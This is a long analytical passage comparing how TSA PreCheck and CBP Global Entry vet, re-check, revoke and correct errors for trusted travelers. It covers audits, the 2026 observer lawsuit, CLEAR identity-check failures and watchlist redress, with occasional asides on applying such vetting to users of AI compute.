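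Conditional approval lets the applicant book an interview. The vetting officer is supposed to grant it even when the application has unresolved problems, and to write comments for the interviewer. Under the older operating procedures that CBP (2019) released in heavily redacted form, an applicant who didn't book within 120 days automatically lost the application.

The interviewer can require court documents before approving an applicant. CBP makes its final decision only after it has the fingerprint results, so an applicant whose answers satisfy the interviewer can still be rejected.

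Foreign applicants are also harder to vet because U.S. agencies hold fewer records about people who have lived elsewhere. Under the older procedures, CBP relied on other governments for part of the vetting. British applicants had to bring a police certificate from home, and Germans first had to join their own government's trusted traveler program.

### The duty to refuse in cases of doubt

The 2016 edition of CBP's internal handbook, which DHS OIG quotes, tells officers, "Generally, if low-risk status cannot be determined, the application must be denied." The applicant has to remove the doubt, and officers aren't supposed to approve applicants merely for lack of decisive evidence against them.

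The handbook also replaces some of the discretion with a fixed rule, called the strict standard. An applicant may have only one misdemeanor or minor conviction, which must be more than ten years old and must not involve narcotics, weapons, pornography, smuggling, trafficking or currency reporting. This is far stricter than TSA's list. CBP issued a new handbook in 2022 and may have changed the rule, but we can still use the 2016 version to compare roughly how the two programs treat the same record.

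| Applicant's record | PreCheck | Global Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Murder conviction 40 years ago | Permanently disqualified | Fails the strict standard |
| Felony drug dealing, convicted eight years ago, never in prison | Outside the seven years, though TSA could still refuse | Fails the strict standard |
| One shoplifting misdemeanor 12 years ago | Not on the list | Within the strict standard's exception |
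| Arrest last year, charges dropped | Not on the list | Possible reason for refusal |
| Customs violation last year | Not on the list | Possible reason for refusal |
| Under investigation, no indictment | Not on the list, though intelligence records may count | Possible reason for refusal |

CBP denied 2.4% of applicants across its four programs between October 2019 and March 2023, according to GAO, which is about 40 times TSA's rate. CBP's stricter standard is probably a large part of the reason, but CBP also searches more systems and vets many people who aren't U.S. citizens.

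### A published list or a judgment about risk

A published list of disqualifying offenses lets applicants predict the result. Someone with a ten-year-old robbery conviction can check, before paying to apply, whether it still disqualifies them under TSA's time limits. The list also lets applicants challenge a refusal on specific grounds. GAO reports that TSA's letters may name the offense, its approximate date and what happened in court, so an applicant whose case was dismissed knows what to prove.

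CBP's denial letters may give only "criminality", "incomplete or inaccurate information" or "other" as the reason. Sometimes the agency can't explain further. In GAO's example, an applicant has a connection to a known drug smuggler, and CBP can't disclose that it knows. The applicant might have an innocent explanation (the smuggler could be a cousin or a former roommate) but never learn that they needed to give it. Global Entry applicants can ask for a review, but under the Code of Federal Regulations the process is wholly discretionary and creates no legal right.

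PreCheck has some of this secrecy too. *TSA PreCheck Comments* (2013), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, objected to the broad Privacy Act exemptions that DHS proposed for PreCheck's files. The Act gives people rights to see and correct the records federal agencies hold about them. TSA answered that the similar exemptions for TWIC and hazardous-materials drivers struck the right balance and let applicants correct errors. That answer is fairly convincing when TSA refuses someone because of a criminal conviction, which it discloses in its letter, but much less convincing when it refuses someone because of an intelligence record.

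A list of disqualifying crimes misses any crime left off it, and an attacker can read the list and choose a recruit who passes. TSA's list includes arson and seaport fraud but has no entry for breaking into computers, and the closest category is fraud. An agency that copied the list to vet compute users would have to rely on a catch-all clause to cover the most relevant crime. CBP's standard has no such gap, because an officer can count any arrest or investigation that seems relevant.

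Discretion can also help applicants. The CBP Ombudsman, the official who reviews refusals, may admit someone who committed an offense decades ago and has kept a clean record since. TSA's review process corrects the record but makes no exceptions to the criteria.

The choice should depend partly on how much a refusal harms the applicant. A refused Global Entry applicant only has to use the normal line, but a researcher who could no longer rent the chips for a project would lose far more, so the argument for published grounds and specific letters seems much stronger for the researcher.

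### The 2019 audit of Global Entry vetting

DHS OIG tested how well CBP officers applied their own standard. Its auditors drew a random sample from the 663,936 people whom CBP had approved in fiscal years 2016 and 2017 despite a potential match on the worksheet. They checked whether officers had handled each person's criminal, customs and immigration history correctly, and found that four people in the sample were ineligible.

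- One had applied with a passport that someone had reported lost or stolen. The vetting officer marked the match "positive-irrelevant", so the enrollment center never asked about it.
- One had a match to a Homeland Security investigation. The vetting officer marked it "inconclusive" but didn't write down what the interviewer needed to find out, and the interviewer approved the applicant.
- One had several arrests and misdemeanors. The vetting officer excused two charges, but the rest still broke the strict standard.
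- One had a narcotics violation from 2010. The vetting officer had asked for court documents, and the interviewer approved the application without getting them.

The public version of the audit hides the sample size, which makes the four errors it reports hard to interpret. It discloses that the auditors needed at least 272 files and drew more. With exactly 272 files, four errors would be a rate of 1.5%, or about 9,800 people in the group of 663,936. The real sample was larger, so the auditors' estimate must have been lower. The uncertainty is wide either way, with a 90% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 3.3% for four errors in 272 files.

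Even the unredacted figure wouldn't be an error rate for Global Entry as a whole. The program had more than 5.4 million members in June 2018, and the sample came only from recently approved people with a potential match. Mistakes in labeling a match can only happen in that group, so applying its rate to all members would probably exaggerate this kind of error. The sample also left out missed matches, where CBP's search failed to link an applicant to their own record and the worksheet showed nothing. And it included nobody CBP had refused, so it can't show how often officers wrongly turned people away.

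The auditors blamed officers who didn't follow procedure and a handbook that didn't explain it well enough. The program office had defined the four labels, but not in official policy. CBP also did little to catch its own mistakes. Vetting center staff were supposed to review at least 20 randomly chosen applications a month, but in 2016 and 2017 they fell short in 16 of 24 months, including 12 in which they reviewed none.

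A fifth case, which the auditors found outside the random sample, shows how uncertain the standard could be. An officer had found marijuana seeds in a member's car at a border crossing, and the vetting center thought this didn't justify removal. After the auditors raised the case, CBP headquarters revoked the membership, then restored it after talking to the vetting center.

CBP accepted all six of the audit's recommendations and promised national training, job aids and a clearer handbook by the end of February 2020, but it rejected the audit's conclusion that Global Entry was vulnerable to exploitation. CBP told Medill News Service that none of the people the auditors identified had links to national security concerns and that half of them qualified to have their membership back. It had already argued that the person with the match to an investigation should stay in the program because it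 couldn't establish a high-risk association. That defense is strange because CBP's handbook generally requires refusal when low risk is uncertain.

Jeff Price, an aviation management professor quoted in the same article, called a few bad approvals "the noise of the system" and thought that systemic problems deserved more attention. He is probably right about the arrests and the narcotics violation, which are weak evidence of whether someone threatens the border. The passport case is more serious because every database search depends on knowing who the applicant is, and CBP set aside a warning about the identity document itself.

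### What a background check can find

Both programs check applicants against existing records. The checks can find a conviction, an open warrant or a customs fine, and sometimes a known association with a suspect. They are only as good as the records, so they miss crimes that nobody reported or that a foreign police force never shared.

A background check cannot predict a first offense, because someone who has never broken the law but plans to do so next month has the same file as someone who never will. Repeated checks after admission can find a new arrest, but only after it has happened.

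The officer at a Global Entry interview might notice something that isn't in any database, such as a story that keeps changing, but there is little evidence about how often this works. The inspector general's auditors watched 43 interviews but reported only on whether officers followed procedure, not on whether they could tell when an applicant was lying. The officer also has very little to ask about when an applicant has no record.

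## Renewal, daily re-checks and loss of membership

TSA and CBP approve people based on records that go out of date, and membership lasts for years. Both agencies therefore check members again at renewal and between renewals.

### The five-year term

A PreCheck member's security threat assessment lasts up to five years and ends early if something disqualifies the member. Global Entry also has a five-year term, but CBP counts it from the member's next birthday, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) explained. Someone who joins shortly after a birthday gets almost six years.

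To renew, a PreCheck member pays again, updates details such as an address, and answers the eligibility questions again. TSA then runs a new assessment, combining the updates with data it already holds. Most members can renew online, without anyone comparing their face with their documents again. Members whose new name isn't yet in TSA's system have to update it first or renew in person. If a member switches vendors, TSA gives the new vendor the old data to send to the FBI.

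Renewal therefore repeats the records search but mostly relies on the identity check from the first appointment. If the vendor's employee let an impostor through that day, an online renewal five years later probably wouldn't reveal it. TSA may let members submit a new photo once the old one is at least ten years old, so the same photo could last through two renewals.

Global Entry members can apply to renew up to a year before their membership expires. Some members need another interview. According to SmarterTravel, CBP may offer to conduct it when they land after a trip abroad.

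Members who apply to renew before their Global Entry membership expires can keep using it for up to 24 months after the expiry date if CBP hasn't finished processing the renewal, according to The Points Guy and American Express' *How to Renew Your Global Entry Membership*. The grace period was once six months, and CBP first extended it to a year, as Thrifty Traveler's *Global Entry Now Has a 1-Year Grace Period While Awaiting Renewal* reported. The extensions are fair to members, who can't make CBP work faster. They also mean that a person who joined just after a birthday, applied to renew on the last possible day and then waited the full 24 months could use Global Entry for almost eight years on one completed application.

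### Checks between renewals

CBP also checks members between renewals. Every 24 hours, an automated system compares all members' personal details with law enforcement databases, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Trusted Traveler Revocations for Americans Associated with the 2018-2019 Migrant Caravan* (2022). CBP calls this recurrent vetting.

The FBI may keep a PreCheck applicant's fingerprints and compare them with prints it receives later, through a service called Rap Back. If police arrest a member and send the prints to the FBI, Rap Back can notify TSA automatically. When TSA opened PreCheck to applicants, it expected to use recurrent fingerprint checks. It now says recurrent vetting continues until the assessment expires and also covers regulatory violations, lawful presence in the country and known ties to terrorism.

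A search by name and birth date can find a record that has no fingerprints attached, such as a customs fine, but it can also match the wrong person. Fingerprints rarely match the wrong person, but Rap Back has nothing to compare if the police never took prints or never sent them to the FBI.

Recurrent vetting matters much more than renewal for catching new offenses. Suppose a member is equally likely to be arrested at any point in a five-year term. If the agency checked only at renewal, it would learn of the arrest two and a half years later on average. With a daily check, it can learn within a day of the record reaching the database, so most of the remaining delay is the time the police or court takes to enter the record. Many of TSA's roughly 6,600 removals from PreCheck between October 2019 and March 2023 presumably began with a recurrent check.

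Renewal still has some uses. It prompts members to update an old address or name, which makes the daily searches more reliable, and it gives CBP a chance to interview them again.

Neither kind of check can detect an intention or an unrecorded crime, and checking more often doesn't help, because even 1,825 automated searches over five years would find nothing in an empty file.

A daily search of arrest records would be a poor substitute for watching how people use compute. The police might arrest someone months after that person misused a cluster of chips, if they ever found out.

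### How members lose their status

CBP may revoke a membership on essentially the same grounds on which it refuses applicants. These include being unable to demonstrate "low-risk traveler status", according to the Los Angeles Times' *DHS surveilled peaceful protesters and then yanked their Global Entry*. A person can lose membership on that ground without doing anything new, if CBP finds an old record or becomes unsure about a member it used to trust.

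Revocation can happen in two ways. An officer at the border may take the member's card and tell them to book an interview at an enrollment center, where staff ask about the problem and then either return the card or revoke the membership. The vetting center can also revoke a membership remotely, and the member may hear nothing until it is done. The notice can be very short. One member received an email about a change to her status and had to log into her account to learn that her membership had been revoked.

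A former member can then ask the CBP Ombudsman for reconsideration. The Ombudsman may restore the membership if the disqualifying event never happened, for instance because there was no conviction, or if it did but the person is low-risk anyway. This standard is generous as written, since the Ombudsman has wider discretion than the officers who made the decision.

It is still a request, not an appeal. CBP's 2016 handbook for officers states, "There is no formal appeal process for CBP denial or revocation of applications". It adds that CBP will make every effort to use accurate information. A former member who isn't given a reason, though, has to guess what to disprove.

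### Three revocations after the migrant caravan

In late 2018 and early 2019, thousands of migrants traveled together from Central America to seek admission to the United States. Some of the journalists, lawyers and advocates who worked with this caravan later said that CBP had revoked their trusted traveler memberships to harass them. The DHS Office of Inspector General investigated three such revocations, all involving U.S. citizens. It conducted 30 interviews with CBP employees and obtained more than 115,000 emails.

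They found no direct evidence of retaliation, but did find that CBP had revoked two of the memberships without assessing whether the information against the members was reliable.

Those two cases began at CBP's National Targeting Center, which analyzes data to identify high-risk travelers and cargo. Its officers were researching people associated with the caravan and found that five were trusted travelers. They also found information they considered derogatory about two of the five, both women. An official at the targeting center asked the vetting center what kind of information would justify removing someone, and got no reply.

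The targeting center flagged the two women anyway. The public version of the review redacts exactly how, along with most of what the officers suspected. The center's officers hadn't tested their findings and didn't know whether they were disqualifying. They also didn't know that the vetting center never questioned flags of this kind. Officers at the vetting center assumed the information was sound, confirmed that the flags were there, and revoked both memberships.

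The information was weak. The officers had drawn a conclusion about the first woman from something connected with her time in Mexico, without further evidence. They thought the second woman had troubling connections over several years. The inspector general's staff found public information online suggesting that those connections might have come from advocacy work, and it had been available when CBP did its research.

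Nobody interviewed either woman before her membership was revoked. An officer had taken the second woman's card and told her to book an interview, but the vetting center revoked her membership before she could. The first woman asked the Ombudsman to reconsider, and the Ombudsman denied her request. The reviewers couldn't tell from the handbook whether the Ombudsman could examine the reasons for the flag.

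CBP treated the third member more carefully. An enrollment center interviewed him, decided that he was still eligible and gave his card back. It then received additional information and revoked his membership without a second interview. He asked the Ombudsman for the factual basis of the decision, but the Ombudsman refused to explain or reverse it. The inspector general considered the revocation consistent with policy, even though the member never had a chance to respond to the new information.

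The finding of no retaliation rests mainly on how CBP treated other people. The targeting center did the same kind of research on everyone it associated with the caravan, and program members kept their status if it found nothing derogatory about them. This is decent evidence that CBP didn't set out to punish every trusted traveler who had helped the migrants.

It is weaker evidence that their work with the caravan made no difference, because that work was why officers were researching them. If an agency researches one group of members much more thoroughly than the rest, and its policy is to resolve doubts against the member, that group will lose memberships more often, even if every officer acts in good faith. The inspector general also declined to give an opinion on whether CBP had violated anyone's constitutional rights.

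CBP accepted both of the review's recommendations, which were to re-examine the two cases and to issue guidance or training to everyone involved in revocations. It then said it had already re-examined the cases and that both revocations were justified. The inspector general kept the first recommendation open until CBP could show it had considered the public evidence about advocacy work. CBP also pointed to its vetting procedures from August 2021, but these can't have guided the original decisions because they were issued more than two years after the caravan.

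### The 2026 lawsuit by observers of immigration enforcement

In a similar dispute, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and three women sued DHS, CBP and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the DHS agency that arrests and deports people inside the country. They filed the case in a federal court in California on July 24, 2026. EPIC's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that there is a secret policy of recording people who watch or protest against immigration agents. It also describes three memberships that were revoked soon after agents had identified the member.

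| Plaintiff | Encounter with agents | Revocation | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacquelyn Ivey, South Carolina | November 18, 2025 | Ten days later | Restored on March 17 |
| Nicole Cleland, Minnesota | January 10, 2026 | Three days later | Still revoked |
| Anna Walker, California | April 1, 2026 | Five days later | Restored on April 10 |

Cleland had been driving behind cars that she believed belonged to immigration agents. A Border Patrol agent walked up to her, addressed her by name, said he had "facial recognition" and threatened to arrest her if she impeded his work again. She had been a Global Entry member since 2014, and CBP had approved her again in 2024, according to CBS News' *Minnesotan who lost Global Entry after Border Patrol encounter sues federal government*. The revocation notice did not include a reason.

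Agents photographed Ivey's face, license plate and driver's license while she filmed them from a parking lot in Charlotte, and told her she was on federal property. Other agents boxed in Walker's car outside a Target store and pointed phones at her face and license plate. All three women say they did nothing unlawful and had no other contact with law enforcement between the encounter and the revocation.

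The plaintiffs' theory depends on recurrent vetting. CBP vets members mainly through the Automated Targeting System, which searches many government databases and can also use photographs and license plate data. If an agent's record of an encounter is in that system or a database it can search, the next automatic check could find it. The plaintiffs haven't shown that this happened. They infer it largely from the timing and don't know which systems hold their information, as Biometric Update's *DHS accused of tracking immigration observers and retaliating through Global Entry* points out.

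A CBP spokesperson denied the central charge, telling the Los Angeles Times that memberships "are not revoked because someone exercises their First Amendment rights". Todd Lyons, then the acting head of ICE, had written to lawmakers in April that his agency kept no database of protesters. But he acknowledged that agents may collect identifying details during encounters, and that what they record becomes an official government record even if they arrest nobody.

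The timing of the three revocations can't show whether the encounters with agents led to them unless we also know how many observers kept their status. Suppose that 1% of members lose their status each year. The chance of a given member losing it in a given ten-day period is then about 0.03%, so for any one person a coincidence looks very unlikely. But these plaintiffs came forward because they had lost their memberships. If 10,000 members had similar encounters, chance alone would produce about three such cases. Both the 1% and the 10,000 are invented figures, and the 10,000 may be far too high.

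The two restorations seem like better evidence that something went wrong. The Ombudsman reversed Ivey's revocation 13 days after HuffPost published her story. A reporter sent Walker's name and date of birth to DHS on April 9, and she had her membership back the next day. CBP probably would not have restored it so quickly if it had strong evidence that she was a risk. The restorations don't establish a motive, since an agency would also reverse an honest mistake.

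CBP's denial and the women's accounts may conflict less than they seem to. An agent might sincerely record that a woman filming from her car was impeding an operation. The daily check would find the entry, and a vetting officer who couldn't rule out a risk would revoke her membership under the policy on doubtful cases. This could happen without anyone intending to punish speech. The sequence is speculative, but it is close to what the inspector general found in two of the caravan cases.

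Some of the claims may not require proof of a hostile motive, either. The Privacy Act generally bars federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, unless the records are pertinent to authorized law enforcement activity. Much of the case could therefore depend on whether watching agents from a nearby car counts as interference. The plaintiffs want the court to strike down the alleged policy, order DHS to delete the records and stop it from using them to deny trusted traveler benefits. At the end of July 2026 the case was at its earliest stage, and no court had tested the allegations.

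Restoring a membership doesn't necessarily remove the record behind the revocation. Neither Ivey nor Walker has received confirmation that DHS deleted anything, so both worry that the same entry could count against them again. Cleland has stopped observing agents. She told CBS News, "It isn't about losing that privilege, it is about how I lost the privilege". She lost only a place in a faster line, but she learned from it that the government had connected her name with what she was doing in her car that day.

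### The suspension of February and March 2026

The government can also take the benefit away from everyone at once. Funding for DHS lapsed on February 14, 2026, after Democrats and the White House failed to agree on changes to immigration enforcement. A week later, on a Saturday evening, the department announced that it was suspending TSA PreCheck and Global Entry. Airlines for America, which represents the major carriers, complained of "extremely short notice", according to Fortune's *TSA PreCheck and Global Entry airport security programs are suspended* (2026).

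DHS soon exempted PreCheck, but Global Entry's lanes were closed from February 22 to March 11. The Ombudsman had nothing to reconsider, because CBP hadn't made a decision about any individual.

The department's staffing argument had some basis. Bloomberg Government's *Global Entry Lanes Reinstated Despite DHS' Ongoing Shutdown* (2026) reported that officers had to work without pay and that more of them were staying home as they missed paychecks. Senate Democrats thought the real aim was to inflict pain on travelers. The letter from the Office of Senator Rosen that raised the question of fees also accused the department of using the programs as leverage in the budget negotiations, and noted that Secretary Kristi Noem had hinted at closing PreCheck lanes only days after sparing them. Rosen is a Democrat and had an obvious interest in this reading, but the quick reversal on PreCheck suggests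 that the department hadn't planned the suspension carefully.

Whichever explanation is right, the closure had nothing to do with the risk Global Entry's members posed. DHS never claimed that this risk had risen when the program closed on February 22 or fallen when it reopened on March 11. Because membership is a privilege, CBP can grant it to millions of people without a hearing, and the government can withdraw it just as easily over a budget dispute.

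A 17-day closure in the middle of a training run could be very expensive for a developer who needed trusted status to rent a large cluster and had no standard process to fall back on.

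## Mistaken identity and how errors are corrected

Before an agency can decide whether a record counts against someone, it has to work out whose record it is. A false match links an applicant to another person's record, while a missed match fails to link an applicant to their own. In identity fraud, the search works correctly, but the applicant has used someone else's name and documents, so the agency finds that person's clean history.

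The correct person's file can also mislead an agency, for instance when it shows an arrest but not the acquittal that followed.

### Names and birth dates

Many database searches depend on a name and a date of birth. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist*, an August 2025 audit, lists a shared or similar name or birth date among the reasons people get mistaken for someone on the watchlist, the government's central list of known and suspected terrorists.

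A name and birth date don't uniquely identify people with common names. Suppose 30,000 Americans have the same first and last name, and their birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years, or about 21,900 days. Each of them shares a birth date with 1.4 others in the group on average. If only 300 people have the name, each has about a 1.4% chance of sharing a birth date with another. A middle name or passport number can distinguish two people who match, but only if both records include it.

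An agency could insist on exact matches to avoid confusing namesakes, but it would miss more records that do belong to the applicant. People change their names when they marry, and an Arabic or Chinese name can have several English spellings. Accepting near matches finds more of these records but also links more applicants to records that belong to someone else.

A typing mistake at enrollment can cause both kinds of error at once. If the vendor's employee enters the applicant's birth year as 1978 instead of 1987, the search may miss the applicant's own conviction and find one that belongs to a namesake nine years older.

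### What fingerprints fix

Fingerprints largely solve the namesake problem for criminal records, as long as the police took prints at the time of the arrest. They can clear an applicant whose namesake went to prison, and they can find a conviction under a maiden name.

Fingerprints do much less against identity fraud. If an impostor has never given fingerprints before, the FBI's search finds nothing, and the government now holds the impostor's prints under the victim's name. Later fingerprint checks will confirm the false identity, since the same person gave both sets. Catching the impostor then depends almost entirely on an employee who spends a few minutes comparing a face with a document, and a good forgery or a lookalike's real passport might get through.

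Fingerprints can prove that the police arrested the applicant, which makes the record look more reliable, but they can't correct a file that doesn't show that a court later dismissed the case.

The watchlist can hold fingerprints, photographs and iris scans, according to GAO. An airline booking contains none of these, so the check before each flight still depends on names and birth dates.

### CLEAR's identity checks in 2022 and 2023

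CLEAR had serious problems with identity checks in its own line-skipping service before it began enrolling PreCheck applicants. In 2023 the company identified its members by fingerprint or iris scan at roughly 50 airports, and they could skip the ID scan by a TSA officer. They still went through normal security screening.

In July 2022 a man got through CLEAR's lane at Washington National Airport with ammunition in his bag. The X-ray detected it, and police then found that he was traveling under a false identity, according to One Mile at a Time's *TSA Raises Major CLEAR Security Concerns*. Bloomberg later investigated CLEAR's enrollment process, and its sources said that some enrollment photos showed only a chin, a shoulder or the top of a head, according to CBS News' *TSA probes Clear after it let through a passenger carrying ammo*. When the facial recognition software flagged a new customer,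 a CLEAR employee could verify the person manually. TSA questioned almost 49,000 cases in which CLEAR enrolled customers the software had flagged.

The 49,000 customers were about 0.3% of the more than 16 million members CLEAR had in mid-2023. Most were probably honest, since a badly framed photo, such as one of a customer's chin, won't match a driver's license even if the customer is honest. The figure is best read as a count of identities that CLEAR hadn't properly established, and it doesn't show how many were false.

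CLEAR (2023) called Bloomberg's article inaccurate and blamed the July incident on "a single human error" unrelated to its technology. It said it had ended the practice behind the error and re-enrolled the affected customers. A single error may explain the case of the man with the ammunition, but it is a weak defense because CLEAR had chosen to let employees override the software, and they seem to have done so tens of thousands of times. CLEAR also said TSA had been checking its members' IDs for six months without finding a problem. Those checks took place after CLEAR says it ended the practice, so they are better evidence about the repaired process than about the old one.

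In two incidents in January and March 2023, CLEAR employees escorted people who weren't members past the ID check, one of them with a boarding pass from the garbage, according to the Washington Examiner's *Lawmakers raise airport security concerns after breaches involving private company*. Neither incident involved a false identity, and neither person boarded a plane.

In a December 2022 letter, Thompson and Katko (2022), the two senior members of the House Homeland Security Committee, had already asked TSA to verify every passenger's identity with its own staff and technology. They also asked how the weaknesses would affect CLEAR's plan to enroll PreCheck applicants. In June 2023 TSA demanded that its own officers verify the identities of CLEAR's customers, but the requirement hadn't taken effect by late July. Citing national security, TSA refused to describe the breach, but it told reporters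 that reliable identity checks were "foundational to aviation security", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023).

TSA still made CLEAR a PreCheck vendor in April 2024, 21 months after the false-identity case. The decision is defensible because TSA does the PreCheck background check itself and verifies members' IDs at the checkpoint, so CLEAR's employees are not the only people comparing faces with documents. But they make the comparison that determines whose history TSA searches, and that step went wrong in CLEAR's own program.

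### Face comparison at the checkpoint and the border

Face-comparison software gives a pair of photos a similarity score and accepts them as a match if the score is above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold keeps out more impostors but rejects more genuine members, so we can't judge the software by a low rate of one error without knowing the rate of the other.

TSA says it studies the accuracy of its systems in laboratories and at airports, but its public page on Touchless ID includes no error rates. If the software can't match a passenger, an officer checks the person's ID in the usual way, so members still have to carry one. A member who is wrongly rejected is therefore delayed by perhaps a minute.

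CBP began using new cameras to identify Global Entry members at Philadelphia International Airport on October 13, 2026. Two cameras photograph members as they walk into the Global Entry area, and software compares their faces with the information from their applications, according to PhillyVoice (2026). Members who match can leave, while others may have to show travel documents or see an officer. The cameras replace kiosks where members answered customs questions, and CBP expects to install them in up to 38 terminals at 30 airports, according to CAPA's *US CBP deploys updated Global Entry arrival processing experience at Philadelphia Airport* (2026).

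Even a small error rate would affect many people. If every one of the 22.7 million Global Entry uses in 2025 had gone through such cameras and 1% of the comparisons had failed, about 620 members a day would have needed help. (The 1% is invented.)

Members apparently don't present a document first, so the software presumably has to pick each face out of a collection of photos. The size of that collection strongly affects how often the software accepts a stranger. If a stranger has a one-in-a-million chance of matching any given photo, the chance of a false match against 300 photos from one flight is about 0.03%. The same stranger would match about 14 people on average in a collection of all 13.8 million Global Entry members.

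Face comparison can also preserve a mistake from enrollment. If the photo on file is an impostor's, the software will match the impostor to it at every arrival. Comparing the traveler with an older passport photo is safer, unless the impostor also obtained the passport by fraud.

Privacy protections differ by nationality and program. PhillyVoice, citing United Airlines, reports that CBP keeps a U.S. citizen's photo for 12 hours but may hold other members' photos for up to 14 days. A Global Entry member who refuses the photo must use the regular customs line and so loses the benefit they paid for. PreCheck members who don't opt in to Touchless ID can still use the ordinary PreCheck lane.

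### Redress through DHS TRIP

Redress is the procedure for asking the government to correct an error or reconsider a refusal. The main route for problems at airports and borders is the DHS Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP), which opened in 2007. TSA runs it for the whole department. People can use it if they believe officials wrongly delayed them, kept them off a flight or singled them out for extra screening. Refused Global Entry applicants can use it too, although CBP's Ombudsman handles most refusals and refers people to DHS TRIP when the problem involves the watchlist.

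The traveler fills in a form, which takes about half an hour, and sends a copy of a passport or other photo ID. TSA staff pass the request to the agencies that hold the relevant records. In watchlist cases, these include the FBI's Threat Screening Center, which maintains the list. The traveler eventually gets a letter.

If the traveler only shares a name with the person on record, TSA adds the traveler to its Cleared List, and CBP creates an override so that its officers won't keep sending them for further inspection. The traveler may also get a seven-digit redress number to enter when buying airline tickets. These exceptions don't remove the other person's record, which may be accurate, so a traveler who forgets the number can have the same trouble again.

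DHS expects about 26,000 requests a year and assigns ten full-time TSA employees to them. That averages 48 minutes of TSA staff time per request, not counting other agencies' work. This is probably enough to resolve a simple misunderstanding but seems very little for a disputed identity.

Few requests have anything to do with the watchlist. Between December 7, 2021, and September 30, 2023, U.S. citizens, nationals and permanent residents submitted roughly 20,000 requests, of which 289 (1.5%) came from people who were on the watchlist or had been mistaken for someone on it. GAO found these outcomes:

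| Outcome | People | Share of the 289 |
|---|---|---|
| No change to watchlist status | 171 | 59% |
| Taken off the watchlist | 88 | 31% |
| Never on it, but mistaken for someone who was | 21 | 7% |
| Moved to a less restrictive part of the list | 9 | 3% |

Only about one in a thousand redress requests involved a false match to a watchlist. This probably understates the problem, because some people who are pulled aside for extra screening never complain, and most have no way of knowing why it happened. Still, it suggests that extra screening usually has a more ordinary cause, such as random selection.

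The 88 removals are more worrying because these people really were on the list. Nearly a third of the people with a watchlist-related complaint came off the list afterward. This doesn't show that a third of all entries are mistakes, since people with strong cases may be more likely to complain, and an entry can be justified when an agency makes it but not years later. Still, some of the 88 would probably have stayed on the list longer if they hadn't complained.

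Official figures on response times are old. DHS (2010) gave a median of 64 days to close a case as of January of that year, including the time applicants took to send missing documents. DHS preferred the median because a few very long cases distorted the average. The agencies involved in watchlist cases had no overall time frame for them when GAO reviewed the agencies, and GAO recommended that they set one. They accepted all 24 of GAO's recommendations, but 23 were still open in August 2025.

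### What applicants are not told

The government's general policy is to neither confirm nor deny that someone is on the watchlist, and it usually gives the same answer to freedom of information requests. According to government documents that GAO cites, the reason is that disclosure could reveal how agencies investigate people and let a suspect change their behavior or destroy evidence.

This policy also keeps innocent people from finding out whether they are on the list, and it would be hard to make an exception for them. If TSA told every unlisted applicant that they were not on the list, anyone who wasn't told this could guess that they were on it.

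The one exception is for U.S. citizens, nationals and permanent residents whom an airline has turned away because they are on the No Fly List. They can ask for confirmation of their status and, where possible, the reasons for it, then submit evidence and appeal to the TSA administrator. Nine people asked for this information in the period GAO studied. One was moved to a less restrictive list, and the other eight cases were still open when the period ended. The only appeal to the TSA administrator failed.

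A PreCheck applicant has no such right, even though the watchlist can affect the application. GAO describes a category called "Watchlist Exceptions" for people who don't meet the government's standard of reasonable suspicion but have some connection to a known or suspected terrorist. TSA receives this category to check PreCheck applicants, and U.S. citizens in it may lose access to low-risk screening. Someone could therefore fail because of a relative or an old business partner, without anyone suspecting them of anything. This must be rare, since nearly all of TSA's refusals are for criminal offenses, but these applicants are the least able to defend themselves.

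### *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security*

The case of Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, shows how hard it can be to correct a file that belongs to the right person but contains an error. In November 2004 an FBI agent filled in a form to nominate her to several watchlists. The form asked him to tick the lists she should *not* be on, but he ticked the ones he wanted her on. He left the No Fly List blank, which put her on it.

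On January 2, 2005, Ibrahim arrived at San Francisco's airport needing a wheelchair after surgery. Police handcuffed her and held her for about two hours. Officials took her off the No Fly List almost at once, and she flew the next day. Later that month the State Department revoked her visa. One of its officials had written that the pending revocations, including hers, contained "virtually no derogatory information", but that he would treat the existence of an investigation as enough to revoke a visa. Ibrahim tried to return to Stanford in March but could not board her flight.

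She asked TSA for a review that month, using the procedure that preceded DHS TRIP. TSA took more than 11 months to answer. It wrote that it had reviewed any relevant records and corrected them where it found that necessary (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2014). TSA could truthfully have sent the same letter to someone it had cleared or to someone it still considered a terrorist.

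Ibrahim had sued by then. The government resisted disclosure for years, and she learned of the mistake only in 2013, more than seven years after filing. At trial, the government's lawyers conceded that she had never been a threat. The judge compared the spread of such information through linked databases to "a bad credit report that will never go away". He ordered the government to correct all its records of the mistaken 2004 listing and to certify that it had done so. The court also found DHS TRIP inadequate for due process, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

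Her lawyers, who had worked without pay, asked the government for about $3.9 million in fees and expenses but got about $455,000. In 2019 a federal appeals court told the lower court to recalculate the award. Judge Wardlaw's opinion in *Ibrahim v. U.S. Dep't of Homeland Sec.* notes that the government had still not let Ibrahim back into the country. She remained on part of the watchlist under a secret exception to the normal standard.

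Ibrahim's case is old and extreme. In 2004 agencies had no uniform standard for nominating people to watchlists, and today's procedure for explaining No Fly listings would give a U.S. citizen more information. Ibrahim was also a foreigner who needed a visa, so the mistake could harm her in ways it couldn't harm an American applying for PreCheck. But better identity checks, such as fingerprinting, wouldn't have helped her, because every agency had identified her correctly.

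### Who bears each error

A wrongly refused applicant suffers nearly all the harm from the mistake. They lose the fee and the chance to use the faster line, and then have to prove that a record is wrong or belongs to someone else, possibly without knowing which record it is. The agency loses very little, and other travelers don't notice.

Wrongly admitting someone exposes the public to a small extra risk on each flight. Usually nothing happens, so nobody discovers the error. In cases of identity fraud, the person whose name the impostor used may also have to explain the impostor's record later.

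Officials have a reason to refuse doubtful applicants, because an attack by a member would be a national scandal, while a mistaken refusal leads to a complaint at most. CBP's rule on doubtful cases fits this incentive. TSA's very low refusal rate doesn't, perhaps because the published list leaves less to officials' judgment and members still go through screening.

For compute, a correction might have to reach many private companies. If each cloud provider kept its own copy of a shared list of refused customers, a developer could clear their name with the agency that made the mistake, and some providers could still refuse to rent to them. The program would need something like the order in Ibrahim's case, with someone responsible for correcting every copy and confirming the corrections.

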